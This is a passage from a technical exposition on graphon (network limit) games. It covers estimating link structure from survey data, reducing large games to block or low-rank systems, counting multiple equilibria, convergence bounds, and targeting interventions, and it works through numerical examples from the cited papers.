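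Choosing better groups is more practical. If 60% of one district belonged to the first community and 60% of the other to the second, average answers would differ between communities, and a large enough survey could tell them apart. A questionnaire should therefore cover traits related to who is linked to whom.

Tseng's theorem covers only weak communities, in which both link rates are within about 1.6 percentage points of one half, so an analyst who ignored them would get each link probability wrong by no more than that. An analyst who uses only average answers can also miss much stronger communities, although correlations between people's answers may reveal them. If two equal communities have link rates of 0.6 within and 0.2 between, everyone expects to know 40% of any district split evenly between them. The analyst would then use the crowd model, which gives the wrong actions for these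 link rates if the communities have different θs, as in the previous section's example.

### Estimating a graphon from one network

An analyst who can observe individual links does not need to know the groups in advance. For a dense network, one method is to start with the eigenvalues of A/N. Chance variation in the links produces eigenvalues up to about 1/√N, or 0.032 for 1,000 players, so only larger ones are clear evidence of structure. The two-community graphon has two eigenvalues well above this threshold, at about 0.605 and 0.195. Their eigenvectors separate the two communities, and the analyst can then count links within and between them.

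A single network gives less information about the location graphon, whose first three eigenvalues are about 0.101, 0.025 and 0.011. Links are rarer there, so chance variation with 1,000 players reaches only about 0.02, but only the first two eigenvalues exceed that level. With 10,000 players, it falls to about 0.006, which is low enough to detect the third as well.

For a block model with K unknown groups, the smallest worst-case mean squared error in the link probabilities is of order

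K²/N² + (log K)/N.

The first term contains K² because that is roughly how many link rates must be estimated from about N² pairs. The second term is the error added by having to work out which of the K groups each player belongs to. With four groups and 1,000 players, the formula gives a typical error of about 0.04, before an unknown constant factor. A smooth graphon can be approximated with about √N blocks. The mean squared error is then of order (log N)/N, which gives a typical error of about 0.08 for 1,000 players.

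Errors are much smaller when link rates differ clearly between groups. Tseng cites Zhang and Zhou's result that the share of players placed in the wrong group can fall exponentially, and Gao and colleagues' polynomial-time method for refining an initial grouping. Once nearly everyone is in the right group, the estimated link rates are about as accurate as if the groups had been known.

A model can also predict links from observed traits instead of hidden groups. Chandrasekhar and Lewis show that with a fixed number of traits, such as distance between homes, the error in the model's parameters is of order 1/N. If the number of groups grows in proportion to the population and each group has its own sociability, the error is of order √((log N)/N), even when the groups are known.

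### What the data cannot recover

An estimated link probability does not show whether a particular link exists. *Recovering Unobserved Network Links from Aggregated Relational Data* (Tseng, 2025) therefore treats the actual links, their probabilities and the model's parameters as separate targets. The distinction matters most when one player has outsize influence. Breza and colleagues give the example of a dominant retailer in a supply chain and suggest asking directly about links to that firm.

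Link data identify a graphon only up to a relabelling of types, so they cannot show which types have the strongest incentives. Suppose two communities of equal size have link rates of 0.8 and 0.2 within them and 0.1 between them, with α = 1. The average action is about 2.37 if the densely linked community has θ = 2 and the other has θ = 1, and about 2.09 if these values are swapped. Separate surveys of links and incentives cannot distinguish these cases unless both record something that identifies the communities, such as household names or a common trait.

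A single network is also only one draw from the process that formed it. If villages have different graphons, a map of one village provides little information about the range of possible networks elsewhere. Chandrasekhar and Lewis's reconstruction method removed little of the bias when all the Indian villages shared one link model. Fitting a separate model to each village worked much better.

All these methods can give the wrong W if the sample is not representative. *Non-Randomly Sampled Networks* (Hsieh, Ko and colleagues, 2018) shows that such samples systematically distort both network statistics and estimated network effects. Suppose members of the larger community in the two-community example are twice as likely to agree to an interview. They then make up about 86% of an induced sample instead of 75%. With α = 1 and θ = 1 for everyone, the limit model predicts that members of this community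 choose about 3.25 instead of the correct value of about 2.59. If response rates depend only on community and a census gives the true community sizes, the analyst can correct the error by reweighting. If the communities are hidden, the analyst cannot detect the error from the sample.

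## Solving the limit game

When players fall into a few groups, the limit game has one equation per group. Take the two-community graphon from the earlier sections, with 75% and 25% of the population and link rates of 0.8 within a community and 0.1 between the two. Parise and Ozdaglar use it with α = 0.8 and θ = 1. Members of a community face the same aggregate and have a single best response to it, so they all choose the same action. Call the larger community's action s₁ and the smaller one's s₂. Their aggregates are

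z₁ = 0.8 × 0.75 × s₁ + 0.1 × 0.25 × s₂ = 0.6s₁ + 0.025s₂,

z₂ = 0.1 × 0.75 × s₁ + 0.8 × 0.25 × s₂ = 0.075s₁ + 0.2s₂.

Putting these into the best response 1 + 0.8z gives

s₁ = 1 + 0.48s₁ + 0.02s₂,

s₂ = 1 + 0.06s₁ + 0.16s₂,

and so s₁ ≈ 1.974 and s₂ ≈ 1.331. The same two equations serve for a hundred players or a million.

Without links between the communities, the actions would be 1.923 and 1.190. These links raise the smaller community's action by 0.14 and the larger one's by only 0.05, because members of the smaller community have about 27% of their links with the other community, compared with 4% for members of the larger one.

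The four coefficients in the aggregates form a matrix whose eigenvalues are about 0.605 and 0.195, the same as the graphon's. The contraction factor is therefore 0.8 × 0.605, or about 0.48, so each round of best responses roughly halves the error. If everyone starts at 1, the first three rounds give (1.5, 1.22), (1.744, 1.285) and (1.863, 1.310).

Members of a community may also have different standalone returns. As long as nobody chooses 0, best responses are linear, so only the average return in each community affects the two equations. If half of the larger community has θ = 0.5 and the other half has θ = 1.5, its average action is still 1.974, and the two halves choose 1.474 and 2.474.

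For K groups, Parise and Ozdaglar write the solution as

s = (I − αE)⁻¹θ,

where E_kl is the link rate between groups k and l times group l's share of the population. Solving a hundred such equations takes about 330,000 multiplications, well under a millisecond.

Avella-Medina and colleagues work through a five-group graphon in which three groups have the same expected number of neighbours. With α = 1.5 and θ = 1, two of these groups choose 1.84 and the third chooses 2.01, because more of its links go to the two best-connected groups. A model based only on how many neighbours people have would not show this difference.

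### Low rank with a continuum of types

A graphon of low rank leads to an equally small system even when no two players have the same type. Suppose that

W(x, y) = g₁(x)h₁(y) + … + gᵣ(x)hᵣ(y).

The aggregate is then z(x) = g₁(x)q₁ + … + gᵣ(x)qᵣ, where qᵢ = ∫ hᵢ(y)s(y) dy. If all actions are positive, substituting s = θ + αz into the definition of qᵢ gives r linear equations:

qᵢ = ∫ hᵢ(y)θ(y) dy + α Σⱼ Eᵢⱼqⱼ, with Eᵢⱼ = ∫ hᵢ(y)gⱼ(y) dy.

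The analyst computes the integrals once, solves for the q's and reads off every player's action from s(x) = θ(x) + αz(x).

Avella-Medina and colleagues use W(x, y) = (x² + y²)/2 as an example. One way to split it is g = (x², 1/2) and h = (1/2, y²), which gives E the rows (1/6, 1/4) and (1/5, 1/6). With α = 1 and θ = 1, the two equations are

q₁ = 1/2 + q₁/6 + q₂/4,

q₂ = 1/3 + q₁/5 + q₂/6.

Their solution is q₁ ≈ 0.776 and q₂ ≈ 0.586, so player x chooses about 1.293 + 0.776x². The contraction condition holds for α up to about 2.56. When α is 90% of that value, player x chooses 5.44 + 10.19x², and the most active player chooses about 15.6 instead of 2.07.

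If the analyst knows the eigenfunctions, the equations separate and can be solved one at a time. The part of θ that lies along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by 1/(1 − αλ), and the part orthogonal to all of them is unchanged. In the two-community example, the multipliers are about 1.94 and 1.19.

Carmona and colleagues also derive explicit equilibria for several applications. In one, people choose how often to visit a city centre and prefer to go at the same time as their friends. In another, firms choose how much to produce when their products compete to different degrees.

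### Infinite rank: truncate or discretise

The location graphon, W(x, y) = min(x, y)(1 − max(x, y)), has infinite rank, with eigenvalues 1/(π²k²) and eigenfunctions √2 sin(kπx) for every positive integer k. The analyst can get back to a finite system by keeping only the largest eigenvalues or by dividing the interval into blocks.

This graphon is a convenient test because it also has an exact solution. Differentiating the aggregate twice gives z″(x) = −s(x), so for θ = 1 the equilibrium satisfies s″ = −αs with s(0) = s(1) = 1. The solution is

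s(x) = cos(√α(x − 1/2)) / cos(√α/2).

With α = 3, the value Parise and Ozdaglar use, the homeowner in the middle of the street chooses about 1.5435. The eigenfunctions give the same equilibrium as a series,

s(x) = 1 + Σ (4/(πk)) · α/(π²k² − α) · sin(kπx), summed over odd k,

and truncation keeps only its first few terms. The even eigenfunctions drop out because θ is the same along the whole street.

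The table gives the error in the middle homeowner's action for α = 3 and for α = 0.9π² ≈ 8.88, which is 90% of the largest value the contraction condition allows. The block models use the value of W at the midpoints of the blocks.

| Method | Error at α = 3 | Error at α ≈ 8.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 eigenfunction | 0.81% | 0.32% |
| 3 eigenfunctions | 0.15% | 0.06% |
| 5 eigenfunctions | 0.05% | 0.02% |
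| 10 equal blocks | 0.13% | 7.4% |
| 100 equal blocks | 0.001% | 0.07% |

Truncation does better when peer effects are strong because it keeps the largest eigenvalue exactly. A ten-block approximation overstates that eigenvalue by 0.8%, which at α ≈ 8.88 raises the multiplier 1/(1 − αλ) from 10 to 10.8. A small error in the largest eigenvalue of an estimated graphon will distort the multiplier in the same way, however accurately the analyst solves the model.

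Block models can also be inaccurate near the edges of the blocks. At α = 3, the ten-block model assigns about 1.10 to everyone on the first tenth of the street, although the homeowner at the end should choose 1. We can correct most of this error by computing each player's aggregate from the block actions and the original W, then taking the best response to it.

To bound the error without knowing the exact answer, let ŝ be the computed equilibrium and let η be the size of the error in the graphon operator, meaning the most by which the approximation can change the aggregates of a profile with root-mean-square action 1. If the contraction condition holds, the root-mean-square error in the actions is at most

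|α| η ‖ŝ‖ / (1 − |α|λ_max(W)),

where ‖ŝ‖ is the root-mean-square computed action. For truncation, η is the largest discarded eigenvalue in absolute value. With three eigenfunctions and α = 3, the bound is about 0.037 and the actual error about 0.0024. For ten blocks, the simple estimate η ≤ 1/10 gives a bound of 0.59, which is too loose to be useful. In practice the analyst would double the number of blocks and see how much the answer moves, although this check comes with no guarantee.

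Jumps in W slow down the convergence of block models. If W changes at a rate of at most L between J jumps along each axis, and the interval has n equal blocks, Avella-Medina and colleagues prove that

η ≤ 2√((L² − J²)/n² + J/n).

Without jumps, the error bound is 2L/n. With one jump, it shrinks only like 1/√n and is still at least 0.063 with a thousand blocks. Placing block boundaries at the jumps avoids this problem. The two-community graphon jumps at 0.75, so two blocks that meet there reproduce it exactly. Ten equal blocks, each using the value of W at its right-hand end, put the players between 0.70 and 0.75 in the wrong community. This lowers the larger community's computed action from 1.974 to 1.871.

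Most graphons have no formula for their eigenvalues, but a computer can find them from a fine grid. Gao and Caines (2019), in *Spectral Representations of Graphons in Very Large Network Systems Control*, cite the theorem that justifies this: if a sequence of graphons converges in cut distance, each of its ranked eigenvalues converges too. The number of eigenvalues to keep depends on how fast they shrink. Parise and Ozdaglar mention networks that grow by uniform attachment, whose limit, 1 − max(x, y), is very close to a graphon of rank 5. The sixth eigenvalue of this limit is 1/121 of its first. Gao, Caines and Huang (2020), in *LQG Graphon Mean Field Games*, use the same kind of decomposition for games played over time.

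When contraction fails, it can be easier to bound the error in payoffs than the error in actions. *Continuous Social Networks* (2024) does this for a game in which lobbies try to influence a continuum of people. It replaces the kernel that describes who influences whom with a block-constant one, bounds the resulting change in the lobbies' payoffs, and uses the bound to study ε-Nash equilibria. In general, if the approximation changes no payoff by more than δ, whatever the players do, then a player who cannot gain by deviating in the block game can gain at most 2δ by deviating in the original one. An equilibrium of the block game is therefore a 2δ-Nash equilibrium of the original, even if the block game has several equilibria.

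### Nonlinear best responses

With nonlinear best responses, the unknowns are the same r or K numbers but the equations are no longer linear. Under contraction, the analyst can solve them by repetition:

1. Start with any values of q₁, …, qᵣ and compute the aggregate z(x) on a grid of types.
2. Compute each type's best response to its aggregate.
3. Integrate these actions against h₁, …, hᵣ to get new values of the q's, and return to the first step.

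This is the continuum version of repeated best responses, except that the computer stores r numbers between rounds instead of a whole function. Parise and Ozdaglar prove that each round multiplies the error by at most the contraction factor for nonlinear payoffs, with λ_max(W) in place of λ_max(A)/N. With five unknowns and a grid of 1,000 types, a round takes about 10,000 multiplications and 1,000 best-response calculations. The same procedure also works for linear-quadratic games in which some players choose 0. If players in a block model have different θs, the analyst must average best responses over the distribution of θ in each group, because the group's mean θ is no longer enough.

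Parise and Ozdaglar give an example that needs no repetition. Players choose actions between 0 and 1, and the best response is θ + αz(1 − z), which rises with other people's effort up to a point and then falls, as it might in a race or tournament. The graphon is W(x, y) = v(x)v(y), so z(x) = v(x)q with q = ∫ v(y)s(y) dy. Multiplying the best response by v and integrating gives a quadratic equation:

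q = ∫ vθ + αq ∫ v² − αq² ∫ v³.

For v(x) = 1/(√2 (x + 0.5)^0.25), α = 0.5 and θ = 0.6, this becomes q ≈ 0.430 + 0.259q − 0.188q². One root is negative, which is impossible when all actions are positive, and the other is about 0.514. Actions then range from 0.710 for the least connected player to 0.723 for the most connected. Iterating from q = 0 also converges quickly, giving 0.430, 0.507, 0.513 and 0.514 in the first four rounds.

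### Finding several equilibria

When the best-response map is not a contraction, the reduced equations may have several solutions, and iterating the map finds at most one of them from each starting point. *Graphon Games with Multiple Equilibria*, by Rokade and Parise, gives methods for low-rank graphons with polynomial best responses and for block models with finitely many actions.

If best responses are polynomials of degree d in the aggregate, the equilibrium conditions for a rank-r graphon are r polynomial equations of degree at most d in r unknowns. Integrals of products of the g's and h's appear as coefficients, as ∫ v² and ∫ v³ did above.

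Suppose two equal communities have link rates of 0.9 within and 0.1 between, and the best response is 12z² − 16z³. As the aggregate rises from 0 to 0.5, this goes from 0 to 1, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The equations are

s₁ = 12z₁² − 16z₁³ and s₂ = 12z₂² − 16z₂³,

with z₁ = 0.45s₁ + 0.05s₂ and z₂ = 0.05s₁ + 0.45s₂. They have nine solutions, and all nine are equilibria.

| Actions in the two communities | Number of equilibria | Do best responses return after a small disturbance? |
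|---|---|---|
| Both 0, or both 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 0.058 and 0.942, either way round | 2 | Yes |
| Both 0.5 | 1 | No |
| 0.974 and 0.276, either way round | 2 | No |
| 0.026 and 0.724, either way round | 2 | No |

Repeating best responses from various starting points would, alone, almost certainly miss the last five. Adding links between the communities reduces the number of equilibria. If the two link rates still add up to 1, five equilibria remain when the cross-community rate is between 0.125 and about 0.167, and three remain above that. In those three, both communities choose the same action.

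Nine is also the most solutions that two cubic equations in two unknowns can have, unless they have infinitely many. In general, r equations of degree d in r unknowns have at most dʳ isolated solutions, including complex ones. For cubic best responses, this bound is 243 at rank 5, 59,049 at rank 10 and about 3.5 billion at rank 20. Some games reach the bound, since K unlinked communities that each have the equilibria 0, 0.5 and 1 together have 3ᴷ equilibria.

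Software for polynomial systems can find all the isolated solutions when there are not too many. In *Polynomial systems arising from Nash equilibria*, Portakal sets up such a system for a finite game with three players and three strategies each. One standard technique, homotopy continuation, starts from an easier system with known solutions and follows each solution as that system gradually changes into the target system. The analyst then keeps the real solutions whose actions lie in the permitted range. If some players' actions are at a bound of that range, such as 0, their best responses no longer follow the polynomial, and the analyst has to solve a separate system for each possible set of groups at a bound.

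When players have finitely many actions, the search is instead over the shares of each group choosing each action, because members who are indifferent between two actions may split between them. With two actions, each group has three possible cases: nobody chooses action 1, everybody does, or the group is indifferent and splits. Once the analyst fixes a case for every group, only linear conditions remain to be checked.

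For example, suppose people in the original two-community model adopt a technology if their aggregate, the share of the whole population that is linked to them and has adopted, is above 0.05. If the larger community adopts, the smaller one's aggregate is at least 0.075, so it adopts too. If only the smaller community adopts, the larger one's aggregate is 0.025, so it does not adopt. Seven of the nine cases are equilibria: nobody adopts, only the smaller community adopts, everyone adopts, and four in which at least one community splits. A split does not last in practice, since one more adopter makes everyone else in that group want to adopt. Ten groups give 59,049 cases, which a computer can check quickly, but twenty groups give 3.5 billion.

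When all peer effects are positive, testing whether the equilibrium is unique takes little computation. Repeated best responses rise to the lowest equilibrium if everyone starts at the lowest action, and fall to the highest equilibrium if everyone starts at the highest. If these two equilibria coincide, there are no others. In the cubic example, the two sequences end at 0 and 1, and the test gives no information about the seven equilibria in between.

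### When the reduced game is still hard

The limit model removes the dependence on N, but a large K can make the game as hard to solve as a large N does. *Approximating Nash Equilibrium in Random Graphical Games* (2021) notes that polymatrix games are PPAD-hard to solve. The copying argument used earlier for finite games also works in the limit. Replacing each of K two-action players with a group of infinitely many copies gives a block game with K groups and the same equilibria. A fast method for solving every such block game would therefore also solve every two-action polymatrix game.

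This argument relies on the negative and asymmetric weights of the hard polymatrix games, but an ordinary graphon is symmetric and never negative. The argument therefore does not prove that graphon games with a common payoff function are hard. It does apply to block models in which some groups want to match some of their neighbours and other groups want to differ from theirs.

When the number of groups is small and fixed, the analyst can still search a grid. Trying every combination of shares in steps of 0.01 takes about 10,000 trials for two groups and 100 million for four. Ten groups would need about 10²⁰ trials, which is too many to run.

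Having few unknowns does not help much if the equilibria form a continuum. This can happen when a player has a whole interval of best responses to a given aggregate, which the quasi-concave payoffs in Otsuka's existence theorem allow. The analyst then needs another reason to choose one equilibrium over the others, even when there is only one unknown.

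## How far the limit answer is from the finite equilibrium

A limit equilibrium assigns an action to every type between 0 and 1, while an equilibrium of the finite game is a list of N numbers. To compare the two, Parise and Ozdaglar sort the players by type and turn the list into a step function, with one interval of length 1/N per player. The three-player line solved earlier becomes a function equal to 1.585 on the first and last thirds and 1.951 on the middle third. If s_N is the step function and s̄ the limit equilibrium, the error is their root-mean-square distance,

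‖s_N − s̄‖ = (∫ (s_N(x) − s̄(x))² dx)^(1/2).

### The convergence theorem

Parise and Ozdaglar bound this error for sampled network games, where the players' types and links are random draws from a graphon W. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- Payoffs are smooth and strongly concave in a player's own action, and z and θ have a bounded effect on the marginal payoff.
- All players choose from the same bounded set of actions.
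- The limit game satisfies the contraction condition.
- W(x, y) and θ(x) change at a bounded rate, apart from finitely many jumps, and θ is bounded.

The error then goes to zero with probability one as N grows. For any δ up to 1/e, with probability at least 1 − 2δ/N, it is at most a constant times

(log(N²/δ)/N)^(1/4).

With δ = 0.05, this rate term is about 0.36 for 1,000 players and 0.07 for a million. These values are not errors in players' actions, because the bound also includes a constant that depends on the game. Halving the bound takes more than sixteen times as many players because of the fourth root.

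The linear-quadratic game violates the second assumption because it has no upper limit on effort. The proof uses that assumption only to bound the size of the finite equilibrium. Parise and Ozdaglar show that such a bound still holds with high probability when peer effects are positive, so the theorem also covers this case.

The proof has two steps. The first compares the aggregates that the sampled network and W produce from the same actions. As in the previous section, η measures the largest possible difference. Part of η comes from the randomly drawn types, which are not evenly spaced, and part comes from the links. By a standard inequality for random matrices, the links contribute at most √(4 log(2N/δ)/N) with probability at least 1 − δ.

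The second step carries this difference over to the equilibria. In the linear-quadratic game, replacing W with the sampled network changes best responses to the finite equilibrium by at most |α|η‖s_N‖. The remaining difference between the equilibria feeds back through W, which multiplies it by at most |α|λ_max(W). The error is therefore at most |α|η‖s_N‖ plus |α|λ_max(W) times itself, and so

‖s_N − s̄‖ ≤ |α| η ‖s_N‖ / (1 − |α|λ_max(W)).

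This is the same bound as for a truncated graphon, with the random network in place of the truncation. Only the limit game has to satisfy the contraction condition. If the finite game has several equilibria, the bound applies to all of them.

### How large the error usually is

A simple example shows how cautious the theorem is. Suppose every pair of players is linked with probability 0.5, α = 0.8 and θ = 1. In the limit everyone chooses 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.667. In a network of 1,000 players, a player has about 500 neighbours, with a standard deviation of about 16, or 1.58% of the population. The neighbours' own deviations nearly cancel out in the sum, so a typical player's action differs from 1.667 by about

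0.8 × 1.667 × 0.0158 ≈ 0.021,

or 1.3%.

| Quantity | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate term in the theorem, without its constant | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Bound from the proof, with constants, at 95% confidence | 0.46 | 0.019 |
| Typical deviation of a player's action | 0.021 | 0.0007 |
| Largest deviation among all players | about 0.07 | about 0.003 |

For 1,000 players, the bound in the second row is about 22 times the typical deviation. A factor of about 6.5 comes from the matrix inequality, which is loose for this network. Another factor of 2 arises because η allows for the worst possible profile, while here all players choose nearly the same action. The last factor, 1.67, comes from treating every error as if it fed back through the whole network, although independent errors mostly cancel.

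Errors that affect everyone feed back through players' responses to one another. Suppose α = 1.8, so that the limit action is 10. Individual deviations are still only about 2.8%, but if the analyst estimates the link rate as 0.505 instead of 0.5, the predicted action is 10.99, an error of 10%. The same mistake at α = 0.8 changes the prediction by only 0.7%. Errors in an estimated W shrink as N grows only if the survey grows too, and for a large population they can easily exceed the error from replacing the finite game with its limit.

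### Jumps and the fourth root

The fourth root comes from jumps in W, as the two-community example with α = 0.8 shows. On average, 750 of 1,000 players belong to the larger community, with a standard deviation of about 14. If the draw produces 764, then 14 members of the larger community occupy positions above 0.75, where the limit function gives the smaller community's action. The error for each of them is about 0.67, which is enough to bring the root-mean-square error across all players to about 0.08. With a million players, the same effect produces an error of about 0.013. The error is about six times smaller with a thousand times as many players, which is roughly consistent with a fourth root.

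An analyst who knows each player's community can compare the player's action with the limit action for that community. For 1,000 players, the error is then about 0.03. Solving the limit game with the actual community sizes instead of 75% and 25% reduces it to about 0.02. Both errors shrink in proportion to 1/√N.

The formal guarantee is much weaker. With all constants included, the proven bound for this game is about 0.63 even with a million players, which is a third of the average action. If W and θ have no jumps, Parise and Ozdaglar obtain a bound on η that falls like √(log N/N), and the error in the equilibrium falls at the same rate.

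### Networks that nobody sampled from a graphon

A real network did not necessarily form by random draws from W. Neuman and Tuschmann (2025), in *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions*, bound the error for any sequence of networks that approaches W in cut distance, with the players in a fixed order. They need no limit on how fast W changes. For the linear-quadratic game with actions of size at most M, their bound for large enough N is

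(√8 |α| M √d + ‖θ_N − θ‖) / (1 − |α|λ_max(W)),

where d is the cut distance and θ_N is the step function of the players' standalone returns.

Because this bound depends on the square root of the cut distance, it guarantees a small error only when the cut distance is very small. With p = 0.5, α = 0.8, M = 2 and the correct θ, the cut distance must be below about 0.0002 to guarantee an error below 0.1. A random network is that close to its graphon only with more than a million players, although the typical error is already 0.021 with 1,000.

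Carmona and colleagues also start from a given sequence of networks, but they measure the distance between equilibria after the best relabelling of the players. This is enough to predict the average action or the share of players who choose more than 2. To predict what a particular household does, the analyst also has to know its type. As stated, their theorem also requires the average squared link strength to converge to that of W. Zero-one networks drawn with p = 0.5 fail this condition because their average squared link strength is 0.5, while that of W is 0.25.

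Parise and Ozdaglar extend their theorem to directed networks and to players who respond to the average of their neighbours' actions. The version for averages requires every type to expect links to at least a fixed positive share of the population. The location graphon does not meet this condition because the expected share falls to zero at the ends of the street.

### Close on average, close for each player, and close in payoffs

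The root-mean-square error can be small even when the error for one player is large. If one player in the random network of 1,000 has no links, that player chooses 1 instead of 1.667, which alone produces a root-mean-square error of 0.667/√1,000 ≈ 0.021. Ordinary variation among the other players produces an error of the same size.

Parise and Ozdaglar rule out such exceptions for sampled networks when W and θ have no jumps. They suppose that everyone plays the limit action for their type, and compare each player's aggregate in the sampled network with the limit aggregate. With N players, every difference is at most a constant times √(log N/N) with probability at least 1 − 3N/(N − 1)², which is 99.7% for 1,000 players. Every player's equilibrium action is then also within a constant times √(log N/N) of their limit action, because switching everyone from limit to equilibrium actions changes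 a player's aggregate by at most the root-mean-square difference between the two.

In the third sense of closeness, the limit strategy is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the finite game, so nobody gains much by deviating from it. Parise and Ozdaglar point out that closeness on average does not directly imply this. The isolated player above would gain 0.667²/2 ≈ 0.22, about a sixth of what the others earn, by switching from 1.667 to 1. Otsuka's definition exempts a share ε of the players from this condition, so this one player's gain would not matter.

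In their supplement, Parise and Ozdaglar prove that, with probability at least 1 − 3/N, the limit strategy is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε of order √(log N/N). This result further requires that W and θ have no jumps, and that a change in the aggregate has a bounded effect on the payoff as well as on the marginal payoff. Taken literally, the no-jumps condition excludes every block model with more than one distinct link rate. In the two-community game, though, each player's neighbours still average out within each community, and a typical member of the larger community would gain only about 0.0003 by leaving the limit strategy.

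For linear-quadratic payoffs, the true ε is also much smaller than the bound from the proof, which limits how much an error in the aggregate can change payoffs. In the random network of 1,000 players, the largest error in an aggregate is about 0.09, so with actions capped at 2 the proof gives an ε of about 0.29. But payoffs are flat near the best response, so a player who misses it by 0.07 loses only 0.07²/2, or about 0.0025. Because this loss is quadratic, the largest gain from deviating falls roughly like (log N)/N.

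### When the limit game has several equilibria

All the rates above depend on contraction. *Graphon Games with Multiple Equilibria* gives two results for sampled networks without assuming it. Both hold with probability one under suitable assumptions. If the equilibria of increasingly large sampled games converge, their limit is an equilibrium of the graphon game. Conversely, every equilibrium of the graphon game is the limit of ε-Nash equilibria of the sampled games.

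Otsuka's theorem gives similar results without sampling, for every sequence of finite games that converges in the stricter sense described earlier. Zero-one networks drawn with p = 0.5, which the sampling approach is designed for, do not converge in that sense. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence.

Both approaches cover only equilibria that converge, and some do not. One example is in Otsuka's game in which any action from 0.5z to 0.5z + 1 is a best response, with a link strength of 0.4 between all pairs. In one exact equilibrium, odd-numbered players choose 0.125 and even-numbered players choose 1.125. As N grows, the step function alternates faster and converges nowhere. Here the analyst can restore convergence by renumbering the players so that the odd ones come first, but in a less uniform network this would also scramble the links.

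Approximate equilibria can also be far from any exact one. Suppose the best response is 1 + z², up to a maximum action of 10, and every pair of players has a link of strength 0.5. In the limit game, it is an equilibrium for everyone to choose 2, since 1 + 1² = 2, or for everyone to choose 10. Now suppose the link strength is 0.501 in a very large finite game. If everyone chooses 2, the best response is 2.004, and with payoff −s²/2 + s(1 + z²) nobody can gain more than about 0.000008 by switching. But in the only exact equilibrium, everyone chooses 10. Otsuka leaves open whether exact equilibria of finite games can approach every equilibrium of a graphon game. In this example, some sequences of finite games converge to the limit game but have no exact equilibria that approach the one where everyone chooses 2.

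Biased sampling matters because a probability-one result covers only networks formed by the assumed random process. Otsuka notes that when sampling is biased, Rokade and Parise's result does not rule out a limiting profile that is not an equilibrium of the graphon game. Suppose members of the smaller community in the two-community example are more likely to join the population, so they make up 40% of it instead of 25%. The finite equilibria then converge to actions of about 1.70 and 1.45, while the original graphon predicts 1.97 and 1.33. A larger population does not reduce the difference. Otsuka's theorem still applies if the networks converge, but the limit is the game with 60% and 40% communities, and the analyst has to identify the right limit before either theorem is useful.

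### Why this does not contradict the hardness results

Finding an approximate equilibrium of an arbitrary network game is PPAD-hard, but a limit game with two equations can give an approximate equilibrium for a game with a million players. The hard games differ from the million-player game in several ways.

They have very few links, at most three per player in the polymatrix games discussed earlier, so the effects of individual neighbors don't average out and their limit is the zero graphon.

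Their payoffs also lack the required strong concavity, because a player with two actions chooses a probability and the expected payoff is linear in that probability. The best response can therefore jump from 0 to 1 after a tiny change in a neighbour's behaviour, and a best-response map that jumps cannot be a contraction. The gadgets that copy and compare numbers rely on these jumps.

Finally, the convergence theorems hold W fixed while N grows, but the hard games have no fixed, simple W. Their links encode a circuit, and a larger circuit needs a new pattern of links. Replacing each player with many copies makes a hard game dense, but the resulting block model is as hard to solve as the original game, as shown earlier.

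The theorem that gives a rate applies only under contraction, where repeated best responses would already solve the finite game quickly if the analyst had the network. The limit then reduces the need for data and repeated computation, but it does not make a PPAD-hard problem easy. Without contraction, the limit can help when W has few blocks or low rank, because the analyst can search for equilibria in a few dimensions.

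### Checks on an actual population

Since the general bounds are so loose, an analyst will usually learn more by testing the limit strategy on the population itself. For a block model this does not require a map of the network. Suppose a member of the larger community in the two-community example reports 580 contacts in that community and 31 in the other, out of 1,000 people. If everyone plays the limit strategy, this person's aggregate is

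(580 × 1.974 + 31 × 1.331)/1,000 ≈ 1.186.

The best response is about 1.949 instead of 1.974, and the gain from switching is about 0.0003.

The analyst can repeat this calculation for a random subsample. If none of 300 randomly chosen players could gain more than ε, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of all players could. This supports an equilibrium in Otsuka's sense, with some players exempt, but doesn't guarantee that no player could gain more than ε. A random sample of 300 players out of 1,000 would miss the isolated player 70% of the time, so it helps to add the players with the most and the fewest contacts.

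The same data can be used to bound the distance to the exact equilibrium. Let r be the root-mean-square difference between the limit actions and the best responses to them. If the finite game has contraction factor c, the limit actions are within r/(1 − c) of its equilibrium. In the random network of 1,000 players, r is about 0.021. If nobody has more than 551 neighbours, c is at most 0.8 × 0.551 ≈ 0.44, so the error is at most about 0.04, roughly a twelfth of the bound from the convergence proof. If r is estimated from a subsample, it has sampling error.

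When no contact data are available for the actual population, the analyst can draw networks of the right size from the fitted graphon and solve the game on each one directly. A hundred networks of 1,000 players take about half a minute at the speeds assumed earlier. The spread of the solutions shows the error from random links. Varying the link rates within their standard errors adds the error from estimation. Neither method can detect a community that the fitted model leaves out.

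If contraction fails and the analyst has the network, they can also test the limit strategy by starting from it and repeating best responses on the finite game. In the example with link strength 0.501, actions rise by only about 0.004 in each of the first few rounds, so an analyst using a loose stopping rule would accept 2 as the answer. But after about 50 rounds, all actions reach 10.

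## Choosing interventions and estimating peer effects through the limit

A government that wants households to invest more can change some people's incentives and let the network spread the effect. In the model, a planner adds an amount y_i to each player's standalone return θ_i before play begins. The planner wants the highest average payoff at the resulting equilibrium, subject to a budget of C per player:

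(1/N) Σ_i y_i² ≤ C.

The cost is quadratic, so raising one player's return by 2 costs as much as raising four players' returns by 1. In the linear-quadratic game, a player who chooses their best response s = αz + θ earns s²/2, so the planner maximises half the average squared action.

The planner has N amounts to choose, and each candidate plan has its own equilibrium. With a general payoff function and 1,000 players, measuring the effect of each adjustment separately requires computing 1,001 equilibria, and a search has to repeat this at every step. The search can also stop at a local optimum, because average welfare is generally not a concave function of the plan.

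### The optimal plan on a known network

Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2017), in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, solve the linear-quadratic problem for symmetric networks. They split θ and the plan y into parts along the eigenvectors of A. As in the limit game, the part of θ along eigenvector k has its own multiplier,

m_k = 1/(1 − αλ_k/N),

where λ_k is the eigenvalue. Let θ_k and y_k be the parts of θ and y along eigenvector k. A small increase in y_k raises welfare in proportion to m_k²(θ_k + y_k) and uses up budget in proportion to y_k. At the optimum, the ratio between the two is the same number μ for every eigenvector, so

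y_k = θ_k m_k²/(μ − m_k²).

The planner then needs only the value of μ, above the largest m_k², at which the plan spends the whole budget.

For the three-player line with α = 0.9, θ = 1 and C = 0.25, the three values of m_k² are about 3.02, 1 and 0.49. The optimal plan raises the middle player's return by 0.600 and each end player's by 0.441. This increases the average payoff from 1.47 to 3.337, compared with 3.313 from raising every player's return by 0.5.

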